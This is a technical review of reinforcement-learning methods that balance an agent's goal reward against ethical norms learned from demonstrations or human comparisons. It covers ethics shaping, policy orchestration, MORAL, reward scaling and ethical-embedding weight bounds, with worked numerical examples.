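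In this case, if there is no goal reward and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the same derivation shows that the agent minimises the weighted sum of its divergences from the groups, Σ wᵢ·KL(π ‖ pᵢ). The minimising distribution is a weighted geometric mean, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the product of the pᵢ(τ), each raised to the power wᵢ. This product is small if any one factor is close to zero, so each group comes close to having a veto. With two equally weighted groups, a trajectory that one produces half the time and the other once in a million runs gets about 0.0007 before rescaling, while an ordinary average would give it 25%.

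Peschl infers that the agent will avoid whatever all groups avoid, regardless of the weights, though he calls this an approximate justification and not a guarantee. The inference can fail. Suppose the first group chooses option X 98.999% of the time and option Y 0.001% of the time, the second group does the reverse, and both choose option Z 1% of the time. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives Z a probability of 61%, even though both groups usually avoid it, because each group almost never chooses the other's favourite.

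In *Delivery* the two groups disagreed much less. One helped people, the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided vases. When the rewards learned from the two groups were combined, agents broke almost no vases at any ratio of helping to cleaning that Peschl and colleagues tried. Once the goal reward was added, agents broke more vases as the weight on deliveries increased.

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. People see two trajectories and say which they prefer, and the probability of preferring one grows with its weighted return, in the same exponential form as in maximum-entropy IRL. The paper's main result is theoretical: the number of comparisons needed to recover the trade-offs to within an error of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, grows in proportion to d·log(1/δ)/ε², where d is the number of objectives. Halving the error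 therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the objectives takes twice as many. A lower bound of order d/ε² shows that no method can do much better.

These bounds assume that the differences in return between compared trajectories are bounded and vary in every objective. The proof sketch also treats each trajectory's return in each component as known, so the result is mainly about learning the weights. Learning the components from comparisons is harder. A person who values helping and cleaning equally gives the same answers as one whose only objective is the sum of the two, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Separate demonstrations for each norm avoid this problem because the designer decides in advance which data belong to which component.

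## Experiments with one goal and one learned norm

### The burning warehouse

In 2021, Peschl twice tested a goal reward combined with one learned norm reward, both times in the burning warehouse. In the conference paper, which uses the single training loop and ten demonstrations, the agent at w = 0.1 rescues workers and also spends time on the goal tile. Peschl calls these results preliminary, but his abstract claims that the agent performs optimally on the goal, given that it respects the norm. He does not report the comparison needed to support that claim, between the agent's goal time and the longest goal time possible for an agent that saves as many people.

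In a more informative test in his thesis, Peschl used the two-step version, so the norm reward f stayed frozen while he trained a separate agent for each of several weights. The weight in the thesis applies to the goal reward, so a norm weight of 0.8 appears there as 0.2.

| Norm weight w | β = w/(1 − w) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 5.7 or more | much less time on the goal tile |
| about 0.8 | about 4 | saves everyone and spends the remaining time on the goal |
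| 0.75 or less | 3 or less | no longer saves every worker |

So the method works, but only in a narrow range of weights. The range would be much wider if the norm reward were exactly 1 per rescue, as it was for the agent that produced the demonstrations. Fetching a worker from the opposite corner and returning to the tile takes at most about 20 steps, during which the robot loses 2 units of goal reward. An optimal robot would therefore save everyone at any w above about 0.67. Very high weights would also work, because after the last rescue the goal tile would be the only remaining source of reward.

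The loss of goal time at w = 0.85 suggests that f also varies between situations in which nobody needs rescuing. The demonstrator was indifferent to the goal tile, so once everyone was safe, f would ideally have the same value on the tile as off it. A trained network is unlikely to match this exactly. At w = 0.85, a step on the tile adds only 0.015 to the weighted sum, so an f only 0.018 lower there would cancel it. Alternatively, f may be accurate enough, but PPO may learn poorly from such a small goal reward.

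In both publications, Peschl's error bars are two-sigma intervals over 100 episodes. They reflect differences between episodes, such as where the workers start, but not differences between training runs. Differences between runs are probably more important, because f itself varied from run to run. An agent with w = 0.8 would behave as if w were 0.85 if a new run of AIRL produced a norm reward 42% larger, and as if w were 0.75 if the norm reward were 25% smaller. Peschl also concludes that a slightly different set of demonstrations can make an earlier search for the weight useless. Repeating the search takes a lot of computation, since training an agent for a single weight takes twice as many steps as learning f.

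The same problem explains how w = 0.1 in the paper and w = 0.8 in the thesis can describe similar behaviour. The corresponding values of β, 1/9 and 4, differ by a factor of 36. But the two norm rewards came from different training procedures and probably had different scales, so the norm wasn't necessarily 36 times as important in the thesis. The paper doesn't state the size of the goal reward, and the workers in it move around. The coefficient of the randomness bonus is w in the paper's formula but fixed at 0.05 in the thesis. Carrying a weight over from one set-up to another therefore requires knowing the scale of both rewards.

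### Ethics shaping

Wu and Lin had combined a task reward with human behaviour four years earlier, using simpler agents. These agents learn with SARSA, an RL algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from the agent's own experience. Wu and Lin's method, ethics shaping, corrects the task reward wherever the agent's policy differs from human behaviour in a way that looks ethically relevant.

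The size of the correction is a coefficient times the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities and people's in the current state. Suppose people help in 95% of cases and otherwise walk on. If the agent helps half the time, the divergence is 0.83. If it helps 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.02, so the bonus for helping almost disappears. A frozen norm reward like the one in Peschl's thesis would stay the same. With ethics shaping, the incentive to comply weakens as the agent approaches human behaviour, which could be a problem for norms that lower the goal reward when followed.

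In the room with the milk and the babies, Wu and Lin simulated the human data with random walks in which people avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones beside them, each with probability 0.95. Agents trained with ethics shaping learned to hurt fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones, and the extra tasks did not noticeably slow their learning. They also comforted more babies than the simulated people did. Wu and Lin attribute this to planning. The human data only show how to act beside a baby, but RL passes the value of the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent can choose a route that leads past several crying babies.

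The other two tests involve driving in traffic. The agent's reward is −20 for a collision and 0.5 for driving straight ahead. In *Driving and Avoiding*, injured cats lie in some of the lanes, and the simulated drivers avoid the cats first and other cars second. Over 150 runs, ethics shaping clearly reduced the number of cats hit and did not significantly change the reward or the number of collisions. In *Driving and Rescuing*, the agent can pick up elderly people with dementia by driving through their positions. Ethics shaping led to many more rescues and about the same number of collisions, but a slightly lower reward.

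The difference between the driving tests is plausible, because an agent can avoid a cat in several ways but can reach a person in only one. It suggests that norms requiring a specific action interfere more with the goal than norms that forbid one. It is unclear how hard the right balance is to find, because Wu and Lin report only the best performance they found after varying the learning rate, the discount factor and the two coefficients. Peschl's sweep is more useful here because it includes the weights that fail.

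### Policy orchestration

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, trained one policy for the goal and another for the norm. A third component, the orchestrator, selects which policy acts at each step. They also considered adding a learned norm reward to the task reward, as Peschl later did, but chose not to. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a journal-track paper at the IJCAI conference, presents the same orchestration approach.

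Their test uses the version of Pac-Man in which the norm forbids eating ghosts. The original game gives the player 10 points for each dot, 200 for each ghost and 500 for winning. It deducts 500 points for losing and 1 for each step. The player can eat ghosts only while they are "scared", for a short time after swallowing one of two capsules.

Noothigattu and colleagues generated 100 demonstrations with an agent that had an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and replaced 3% of its actions with random ones to imitate human error. An IRL algorithm then fitted a reward with four features: dots eaten, ghosts eaten, winning and losing. They rescaled the four weights so that the sum of their absolute values was about the same as in the original game, which gave eating a ghost a norm reward of about −930. The rescaling fixes the scale of the norm reward, which Peschl left open in his sweep.

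Over 100 games, the goal policy scored 1,675.86 on average. The norm policy scored 1,268.52 and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. The highest possible score without eating ghosts is 1,370, so an orchestrator that respected the norm could add only about 100 points to the norm policy's average. The norm policy scored this well because the demonstrators were trying to win. The test therefore provides little evidence about demonstrators who neglect the goal, a case covered by the burning warehouse.

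The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options has the highest expected reward in the current situation. Its only information about the game is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. After each step, which leads to some state s′, it receives the score

(1 − w)·[r_goal + γV_goal(s′)] + w·[r_norm + γV_norm(s′)]

where V_goal(s′) is the expected goal return if the goal policy acts from s′ onwards, and V_norm(s′) is the expected norm return if the norm policy does. Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each weight and tested it on another 100.

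The agent ate many ghosts when w was 0.215 or lower, and almost none when w was above 0.22. This abrupt change resembles the critical weights described earlier, and a rough calculation gives a similar threshold. If only immediate rewards counted, eating a ghost would be worthwhile when 200(1 − w) > 930w, which means w below about 0.18. The measured threshold is somewhat higher, probably because the score also includes the values of the next state.

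At moderate weights, the orchestrator learned to use the norm policy whenever at least one ghost was scared and the goal policy the rest of the time. This is sensible, since Pac-Man can break the norm only when a ghost is edible.

### Interpretability and reachable behaviour

Orchestration makes it easy to see which policy chose each action. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, an observer can check whether the orchestrator picked the goal policy at the wrong moment or the norm policy made a mistake. However, Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the two policies may be hard to interpret, so the observer may not be able to tell why a policy chose a particular action.

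They also object that ethics shaping offers no transparency, because it trains a single policy. That seems slightly too harsh, since a designer can record the corrections and see which actions the algorithm treated as violations. However, the record does not show how the corrections affected a later decision. Peschl concedes that his own method is not directly interpretable, because one neural network represents both the goal and the norm.

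Orchestration limits the agent's behaviour, because the agent can take only actions that one of its two policies would choose. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, with one worker two steps to the left, another three steps to the right, and the goal tile five steps to the left. If the robot rescues the left worker first, it completes both rescues by step 7 and reaches the tile at step 15. If it rescues the right worker first, it completes both by step 8 and reaches the tile at step 11. The second route is usually better for an agent that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, since it delays each rescue by one step but reaches the tile four steps sooner. An orchestrator cannot choose this route because both policies start by going left, the norm policy to reach the nearer worker and the goal policy to reach the tile.

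A related weakness is that the orchestrator's score adds the values of handing control to the goal policy and to the norm policy, but the agent cannot do both. In the warehouse, the score might credit a robot with both spending all its remaining time on the goal tile and saving all the workers. This does little harm in Pac-Man, where the norm matters only for short periods, but it could lead the orchestrator to choose badly when the agent needs the same time for both the goal and the norm.

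Peschl argues that combining the rewards restricts the policy less and can therefore lead to better solutions. The corridor example supports this, although his warehouse experiments do not test the other methods. Ethics shaping also trains one policy on a combined reward, so it could in principle learn to go right first. But its corrections depend on how people behave in each state, so it needs small state spaces or hand-crafted features, which Peschl avoids by using neural networks.

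For many applications, the additional flexibility is probably worth more than a record of which policy chose each action, though perhaps not where someone has to account for individual decisions. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification beyond having maximised its reward. Orchestration also shows which policy chose the action, which helps with debugging but doesn't explain why the action was right.

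### Limits of the early tests

These early results from small grids and simple games show that the methods can work in favourable conditions. The demonstrators were mostly simulated. Wu and Lin generated their "human" data from hand-written rules, while Noothigattu and colleagues and Peschl's thesis used trained agents. Only Peschl's conference paper describes its demonstrations as human, and it used just ten demonstrations. Simulated demonstrators make mistakes that are easy to model, such as taking a random action 3% of the time, but people may also misunderstand a situation or follow a norm only when it is convenient.

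In Pac-Man, the researchers had also made the number of ghosts eaten one of the learning algorithm's four features, so the algorithm had to find only the sign and size of one weight. A designer who doesn't know the norm would not know which features to include. The warehouse is a harder test because the network has to learn from the layout of the grid that the workers matter.

In each test, the demonstrators all followed the same rules consistently, so the results don't show what happens when demonstrators disagree. The results also can't establish that the learned behaviour is ethical in any deeper sense. Knoks and Slavkovik object that researchers often let people train an agent without asking whether those people provide suitable information. Demonstrators who ate every ghost would have taught Pac-Man to do the same, as in the example of the drivers who all speed.

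The methods are hard to compare because researchers rarely use the same tests. In their 2024 review, Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams had very few test settings in common, and that the usual baseline was an agent with no ethical component. Improving on such an agent is easy and doesn't show which way of combining goal and norm is best.

Later work has removed some of these limits. Peschl and colleagues added demonstrators with different norms and learned the weights from comparisons, and other researchers have trained deep RL agents to follow explicitly written norms. In their Craftax tests, Singh and colleagues also examined individual episodes, not only averages.

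## Finding the weights: reward scale and human comparisons

Peschl's warehouse sweep found weights that worked for one learned reward. To reuse a weight, or to choose one without training an agent for every candidate, a designer first has to account for the scale of the rewards. Someone also has to decide how much the norm should count. In *MORAL* (2022), a person makes this decision by comparing pairs of the agent's runs.

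### How scale moves the critical weights

Suppose the norm reward for policies A, B and C from the earlier example becomes ten times larger while the goal reward stays the same.

| Policy | Original value | Best when | New value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | w is below 1/3 | (10, 0) | w is below 1/21 |
| B | (7, 6) | w is between 1/3 and 5/7 | (7, 60) | w is between 1/21 and 1/5 |
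| C | (2, 8) | w is above 5/7 | (2, 80) | w is above 1/5 |

Moving from A to B still loses 3 units of goal return but now gains 60 units of norm return, a loss of 0.05 per unit gained, so the critical weight is 0.05/1.05 = 1/21. Moving from B to C loses 5 and gains 20, so the other critical weight is 1/5. A designer who had chosen w = 0.5 would now get C instead of B, although the robot's options have not changed.

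Peschl removes such differences by dividing each learned reward by the size of the return that the imitation policy earns:

f̄(s, a) = f(s, a) / |J(π_E)|

Here π_E is the policy that AIRL trains together with f, and J(π_E) is its average return under f. Since AIRL has already produced π_E, the calculation needs no further training. If f becomes ten times larger, J(π_E) does too, so f̄ stays the same.

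Dividing by the return cancels the effect of multiplying the reward by a constant, but not the effect of adding one. Suppose f is 1 for each rescue and the imitation policy saves six workers in a run of 75 steps. Ignoring discounting, its return is 6, so a rescue is worth 0.17 after normalisation. Subtracting 0.07 from f at every step doesn't change how policies rank, because all runs have the same length. But the return falls to 0.75, so a rescue is now worth 1.33, eight times as much. Subtracting 0.08 instead makes the return zero, so the division is impossible.

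This could matter in practice, because AIRL adds its own constant. In the ideal case, f is the logarithm of the probability that a demonstrator takes the action, so J(π_E) measures how unpredictable the demonstrators are. If they help in 90% of cases, as in the earlier example with a single decision, f differs by 2.2 between helping and walking on, and J(π_E) is −0.33, so the normalised difference is 6.8. If they help in 99% of cases, f differs by 4.6 and J(π_E) is −0.056, so the normalised difference is 82. The difference in the second case is about twice that in the first before normalisation, and about twelve times after it.

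It would be safer to divide by the gap between the imitation policy's return and a random policy's return. When runs have equal length, any constant added to the reward at each step cancels out of that gap, and the two normalised differences become 2.5 and 2.0. However, trained networks don't reach the ideal case exactly, and Peschl found that his simpler scheme worked well enough in his environments.

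### Inferring weights from comparisons

MORAL stands for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning. Peschl and colleagues first run AIRL separately on each group's demonstrations and add the goal reward as a further component. The algorithm then keeps a probability distribution over preference vectors λ and repeats four steps:

1. It computes the mean of λ under the current distribution.
2. PPO trains the agent for a while on the rewards weighted by this mean.
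3. A person sees two of the agent's recent runs and says which is better.
4. The algorithm updates the distribution to take account of the answer.

The distribution over λ starts uniform over all vectors with no negative component and a length of at most 1, so the agent begins with equal weights. Training on the mean weights is the same as training on the weighted sum of rewards averaged over the distribution, because that sum is linear in λ.

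The update needs a model of how people answer. MORAL uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If r(τ) is the vector of total rewards in run τ, the probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ over τ₂ | λ) = exp(λᵀr(τ₁)) / (exp(λᵀr(τ₁)) + exp(λᵀr(τ₂)))

A person usually picks the run with the higher weighted reward but makes mistakes when the two are close. The length of λ has no effect on which policy is best, but it does affect how consistent the model's predicted choices are, and doubling every weight makes them more consistent.

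By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each λ is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the answer given that λ. Suppose only three norm weights are possible and each starts with probability 1/3. The first run has a goal return of 4 and a norm return of 2, and the second has a goal return of 2 and a norm return of 4. The person prefers the second run.

| Norm weight w | Probability before | Probability of this answer | Probability after |
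|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The mean norm weight rises from 0.5 to 0.61, and a second identical answer would raise it to 0.68. The real algorithm works with continuous weights, so it represents the distribution with a random sample of weight vectors.

Comparisons can compensate for a badly scaled reward, because people's answers will raise or lower its weight. But scale still affects the learning. If all the returns in the example were ten times larger, one answer would cut the probability of w = 0.2 to about four in a million, and a careless answer would be very hard to undo. Scale also changes which policies the initial distribution favours. With the original values of A, B and C, it gives B a 46% chance of being the policy the person wants and C a 24% chance. If the norm reward were ten times larger, B's chance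 would fall to 12% and C's would rise to 84%, so the designer would have favoured C without meaning to.

Peschl tested this in the warehouse by multiplying the goal reward by ten. MORAL handled the change better than a version that chose pairs of runs for comparison at random, but its results varied much more between training runs than before.

### Choosing what to ask

People's time is limited, so MORAL tries to select pairs whose comparison will be informative whatever the answer. Each answer reduces the probability of the weights under which that answer was unlikely. For a given pair, the algorithm calculates how much probability each of the two possible answers would remove, before rescaling, and scores the pair by the smaller amount. It then selects the pair with the highest score.

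With the Bradley–Terry formula, two identical runs would also get the highest possible score, 0.5, even though comparing them would provide no information. Peschl and colleagues replace the formula with a simpler approximation, min(1, exp(λᵀ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)))), when updating the distribution. If they also use this approximation to choose questions, identical runs score zero.

Checking every possible pair of runs would take far too long, so the algorithm samples pairs from the agent's training and keeps the best pair sampled since the last question. This means people can only compare behavior the agent already produces, and can't choose a good compromise it never tries. Peschl suggests training a separate exploration policy to produce more varied runs.

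### Emergency: one goal and one norm

The first test uses *Emergency*, the version of the warehouse with six lost people, and a norm reward learned from 50 demonstrations. A program stands in for the person comparing runs. It prefers the run with more people saved and, in a tie, the run with more time at the fire extinguisher. It answers 25 questions over 6 million training steps, although the results table lists 3 million.

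Peschl and colleagues compare MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP), a method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. DRLHP trains a neural network to predict rewards from comparisons alone. The figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations:

| Method | People saved | Steps at the extinguisher | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 ± 0.13 | 40.1 ± 2.9 | 25 |
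| DRLHP | 5.62 ± 0.17 | 12.3 ± 3.0 | 1,000 |

The two methods save about the same number of people, but MORAL's agent spends more than three times as long on the goal. MORAL also had the demonstrations and the written goal reward, so its 25 comparisons only had to determine the ratio between two rewards, while DRLHP had to learn from comparisons that rescues and the extinguisher matter at all. The result therefore doesn't show that MORAL learns 40 times as much from each comparison. Peschl advises readers to interpret the results with care, and expects DRLHP to do better when norms are complex over time and enough comparisons are available.

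The manual sweep is a better baseline because it uses the same kinds of information as MORAL. MORAL ended close to the sweep's best trade-off for this set of preferences, and it trained one agent instead of one for each weight. With 10 questions it already saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher, and with 5 it mostly rescued people.

The stand-in puts rescues strictly first. A weighted sum cannot always do this, but it can here because time at the extinguisher is limited. A designer who knew the true rewards could therefore also compute a sufficient weight directly.

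### Delivery: several norms and many possible ratios

*Delivery* contains 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases. A run lasts only 50 steps, so the agent cannot do everything. It earns a reward of 1 for each delivery. One learned reward comes from demonstrators who help people, and the other from demonstrators who clean.

Peschl and colleagues gave the stand-in a target ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning. The stand-in preferred the run whose mix was closer to the target, measured by KL divergence. They repeated the experiment with every combination of 1, 2 and 3 as the target ratio. With 25 questions, most agents came close. For example, with a target of two deliveries and three cleaned tiles per person helped, one agent made about five deliveries, cleaned about seven tiles and helped about three people.

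This result is more encouraging because the stand-in doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry model. It judges runs only by their proportions, so for a target of 1 : 1 : 1 it rates a run with one of each as highly as a run with six of each. Any weighted sum with positive weights scores the second run higher. MORAL probably succeeded anyway because RL already pushes the agent to do as much as possible, and the comparisons only had to adjust the mix.

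In a version of the task without deliveries, Peschl compared MORAL with agents trained on the true, hand-written rewards for helping and cleaning. MORAL produced a similar but slightly smaller range of trade-offs. Its agents also broke far fewer vases, which the hand-written rewards had no term for.

The comparison with DRLHP is less informative in this environment because DRLHP was trained towards results that MORAL had already achieved. The answers to its 5,000 comparisons favoured runs that came closer to those results. DRLHP matched the preferred ratios only loosely and, in two of the three settings, failed to learn to avoid vases. Peschl and colleagues suspect that it failed because runs with few broken vases were too rare in the comparisons.

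They also tested whether choosing the questions works better than asking random ones. With more than ten questions, chosen ones led to less than half as much deviation from the target as random ones. Asking 50 random questions gave a worse result than asking 25. With very few questions, however, random ones did better than chosen ones. Peschl's explanation is that an informative answer can rule out a large region on one side of the right weights, which moves the mean away from them until later answers correct this.

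The remaining tests concern unreliable answers. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers in *Delivery* with random ones, the deviation rose sharply, then more slowly as they replaced more. With 30% random answers, chosen questions still did slightly better than random questions answered without errors. In the warehouse, 30% random answers made no significant difference to the average but increased the variation between runs. A random answer is right half the time, so only about 15% of answers were wrong even in the noisiest setting. Real people also make systematic mistakes. They may overlook a broken vase in the corner of the screen every time, and asking more questions wouldn't correct that.

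### Why hostile answers did not break the vases

In another test, the stand-in always preferred the run with more broken vases. The agent used only the two learned rewards, without the goal reward. After 25 such answers, the agent still broke fewer vases than at the start of training, in line with the norm both groups of demonstrators followed.

The theorem behind this is the result described earlier: an agent that maximises the weighted sum of several AIRL rewards also minimises a weighted average of its divergences from the groups of demonstrators, which leads to a weighted geometric mean of their distributions. Let pᵢ be the distribution of group i and wᵢ its weight. If transitions are deterministic and training is perfect, the agent's relative preference between any two trajectories τ and τ′ is therefore

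π(τ) / π(τ′) = Π (pᵢ(τ) / pᵢ(τ′))^wᵢ

Suppose τ goes around a vase, τ′ goes through it, and both groups make τ 50 times as likely as τ′. Then the agent also makes τ 50 times as likely, because 50^w · 50^(1−w) = 50 for every w. A hostile person who changes the weights therefore can't make the agent favor breaking the vase over walking around it.

This argument works only if all groups prefer the same alternative. In the earlier counterexample, both groups usually avoided option Z but disagreed about what to do instead, so the agent could choose Z as a compromise. Peschl proves that the agent will rarely do something if all groups make it sufficiently improbable. But his bound divides by a sum that becomes small when the groups disagree about everything else, which makes the bound too weak to rule out a case like Z.

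The protection also depends on the weights being non-negative. Peschl says a designer can drop this requirement if some reward components may be undesirable. But then hostile answers could make both norm weights negative, which would reward the agent for breaking vases.

Adding the goal reward also weakens the protection, because a hostile person can shift weight to a component that ignores vases. Suppose going through the vase saves enough time for one more delivery. If the norm rewards together have the same weight as the goal, the extra delivery multiplies the relative probability of breaking the vase by e, or about 2.7, which is much less than 50. If they have only a ninth of the goal's weight, the factor is e⁹, or about 8,100, and the agent breaks the vase.

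### When people cannot choose

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person can always say which run is better. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that refusing to choose can be rational when objectives conflict. They allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. In their model, the incomparable answer becomes more likely as the differences between the runs vary more from one objective to another.

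The two runs in the worked example differ by +2 in the goal and −2 in the norm. If these numbers are the person's utilities, then with one permissible choice of the model's parameters, the person calls the runs incomparable 84% of the time and prefers each of them about 5% of the time. MORAL is designed to choose questions that separate different weights, so it would tend to choose the ones people find hardest to answer. A person forced to reply might answer at random, and MORAL would use that answer as evidence about the weights.

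Allowing "incomparable" as an answer has two drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they require leads to a convex fitting problem when there are two or more objectives, so an algorithm may find a solution that is only locally best. An "incomparable" answer also shows that two objectives conflict but not how to resolve the conflict, so someone must still choose a weight afterwards.

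*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the difficulty by giving people a weight vector and asking which run is better under it. The algorithm learns the reward components from many such judgements. The trained policy takes the weights as an input, so they can be adjusted. However, people must imagine what a norm weight of 0.7 means, which is difficult if the components have no familiar units.

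### Adjusting the weights during use

The right weights may also differ between users or change over time. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose training a set of policies in advance, each for a different trade-off, and switching between them during use. The system starts with a default policy and observes the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or tone of voice. If the reaction suggests that something is wrong, the system selects another policy. Switching can be quick because it requires no retraining.

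In one version, the system changes the preference for objective i by

αᵢ · ζ · (observed return − ideal return) − τᵢ

where ζ measures the user's reaction, αᵢ sets the size of the change and τᵢ is a threshold. If the user is displeased (ζ = −1), the norm return is 3 below the ideal, α is 0.1 and the threshold is zero, the norm's preference rises by 0.3. If the user is pleased, the same shortfall lowers it by 0.3, on the assumption that this user doesn't mind.

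Harland and colleagues describe a framework and report no experiments. They acknowledge that the system corrects its behaviour only after it has misbehaved, so people may also be owed an explanation or compensation. A further problem for norms is that the person whose reaction the system observes may not be the person it has harmed. For example, the owner of a delivery robot may be delighted with a fast delivery that forced a pedestrian off the pavement.

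### Weighted reward models for language models

Some researchers also train language models on weighted sums of rewards, with a separate reward model for each quality they want in the text. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) finds initial weights for a set of principles by logistic regression on human preference data. This is closely related to MORAL's update. The Bradley–Terry probability is 1/(1 + exp(−λᵀΔ)), where Δ is the difference between the two reward vectors, and logistic regression finds the λ that makes the recorded answers most probable. MORAL keeps a distribution over λ instead of a single estimate, and it also selects which comparisons to request.

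*REMOR* (2025) applies the idea to a model that writes peer reviews of scientific papers. It uses RL to train the model on a weighted sum of rewards for different aspects of a review. It compares equal weights with weights fitted to human preferences between reviews, some written by people and some by AI. Some of the fitted weights were negative, which would have rewarded the model for doing worse on those aspects. The researchers considered this unreasonable and required all weights to be positive.

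A regression may give a quality a negative weight even if people don't dislike it. When two qualities usually occur together, the regression may give one too much weight and subtract the excess from the other. Requiring positive weights is sensible in that case, but it also means that the designers overrule the data when they disagree with it.

*REMOR* then rescales the fitted weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, makes them add up to nine, and applies a small correction so that no aspect disappears. This changes the trade-offs further, because only the ratios between weights matter. For example, fitted weights of 1, 2 and 3 would become 0, 0.5 and 1 in the first step. The least important aspect would go from a third of the weight of the most important one to almost nothing, although nobody's answers had changed. Dividing all the weights by their sum would have kept the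 ratios.

### Whose comparisons count

MORAL can learn from several groups of demonstrators, but only one person answers its questions. Peschl notes that an expert or a vote must settle the final weights. He connects the method to Harsanyi's theorem, which here supports using a weighted sum of several people's utilities but doesn't determine which weights are fair. Peschl also points out that the theorem assumes people have similar beliefs about how the environment works.

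Pooling answers from several people hides the choice of how much each person's preferences count. Suppose one person's norm weight is 0.2 and another's is 0.8. In the worked example, they prefer the second run 23% and 77% of the time, respectively. If they answer equally often, the pooled rate is 50%, the same as for a single person with w = 0.5. Among the original policies, the first person wants A and the second wants C, but the agent follows B, which may be a reasonable compromise. But if the second person supplies three quarters of the answers, the inferred weight for this pair of runs rises to about 0.64, just because that person had more time. The bounds on the number of comparisons in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* don't address this, since they assume that one weight vector governs all the answers.

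In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) learn a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons, without demonstrations or a written goal reward. They then train a set of policies that weight the teachers differently. An automatic search, rather than the teachers' answers, sets these weights and spreads them over the possible trade-offs. Each stakeholder then picks a policy. In simulated control tasks that included landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer with a robot arm, the method outperformed the baselines and came closest to agents trained on the true rewards.

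Letting each stakeholder make the final choice works well when the trade-off affects only that person, such as speed against energy use in their own machine. But many norms protect other people, and a user who could set a norm's weight to zero would not be bound by it. For these norms, it makes more sense to collect comparisons from the people the agent may affect, or to let users adjust the weights only within limits that others set.

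## Weights large enough to put norms first

For any fixed norm weight, a large enough goal reward would outweigh a violation, but the goal reward an agent can earn is usually finite. A designer can therefore look for a norm weight so high that no achievable gain on the goal outweighs a loss on the norm. The agent still maximises a weighted sum, but the goal reward only affects the choice between policies that are equally good on the norm. This approach suits norms that protect third parties.

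### Ethical embedding

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, call this approach ethical embedding. They start from an "ethical MOMDP", which has three reward components:

- R₀ is the goal reward.
- R_N is zero or negative and penalises violations of requirements.
- R_E is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions.

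A policy is ethical if no other policy has a higher value for R_N or for R_E, so an agent can't make up for breaking rules by collecting praise. A policy is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest goal value among the ethical policies. The task is to find positive weights for which every policy that maximises the weighted sum is ethical-optimal.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such weights exist whenever at least one ethical policy exists, and that R_N and R_E can share the same weight. They fix the goal weight at 1, so their ethical weight is the ratio β = w/(1 − w) used above. For each unethical policy, a large enough β makes it score worse than some ethical policy. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, a single β can be large enough for all the unethical ones. Only ethical policies can then be optimal, and since these all have the same norm values, the optimal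 ones are those with the highest goal value. Neufeld (2022) restates the result for a single norm component as Proposition 3.1 of *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*.

The theorem applies only if an ethical policy exists, and sometimes none does. For example, if a robot can save someone only by trespassing, no policy is best on both R_N and R_E.

To find the weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use an algorithm with three steps:

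1. It computes the policies that are optimal for at least one positive β, using a version of value iteration that tracks whole sets of value vectors.
2. It selects the policies with the highest norm value, counting R_N and R_E together.
3. It finds a β at which these policies score higher than all the others from step 1, in every state.

Their example is a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's way. The agent earns 20 at its destination and loses 1 for every other step. It can throw the garbage at another agent, which costs 10 in R_N, or push it into a bin, which earns 10 in R_E. Three policies are optimal for some β:

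| Policy | R₀ | R_N | R_E | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | β is below 0.24 |
| Spares the other agent but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | β is between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | β is above 0.7 |

The reward for using the bin is worth only 2.4 at the start, presumably because of discounting, and longer delays require a larger weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose β = 0.71, which corresponds to w ≈ 0.42, and an agent trained with Q-learning learned to use the bin. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the approach to several agents that learn together.

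### A simple bound

A designer who cannot compute all these policies can still use a rough bound. Let M be the difference between the highest and lowest goal values of any deterministic policy, and let δ be the gap between the best and second-best norm values. Suppose an agent switches from an ethical-optimal policy to one with a lower norm value. It gains at most M on the goal and loses at least δ on the norm, so its total changes by at most

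(1 − w)·M − w·δ

This is negative whenever β is greater than M/δ. The bound still holds when randomised policies are allowed, because their values are averages of the values of deterministic policies.

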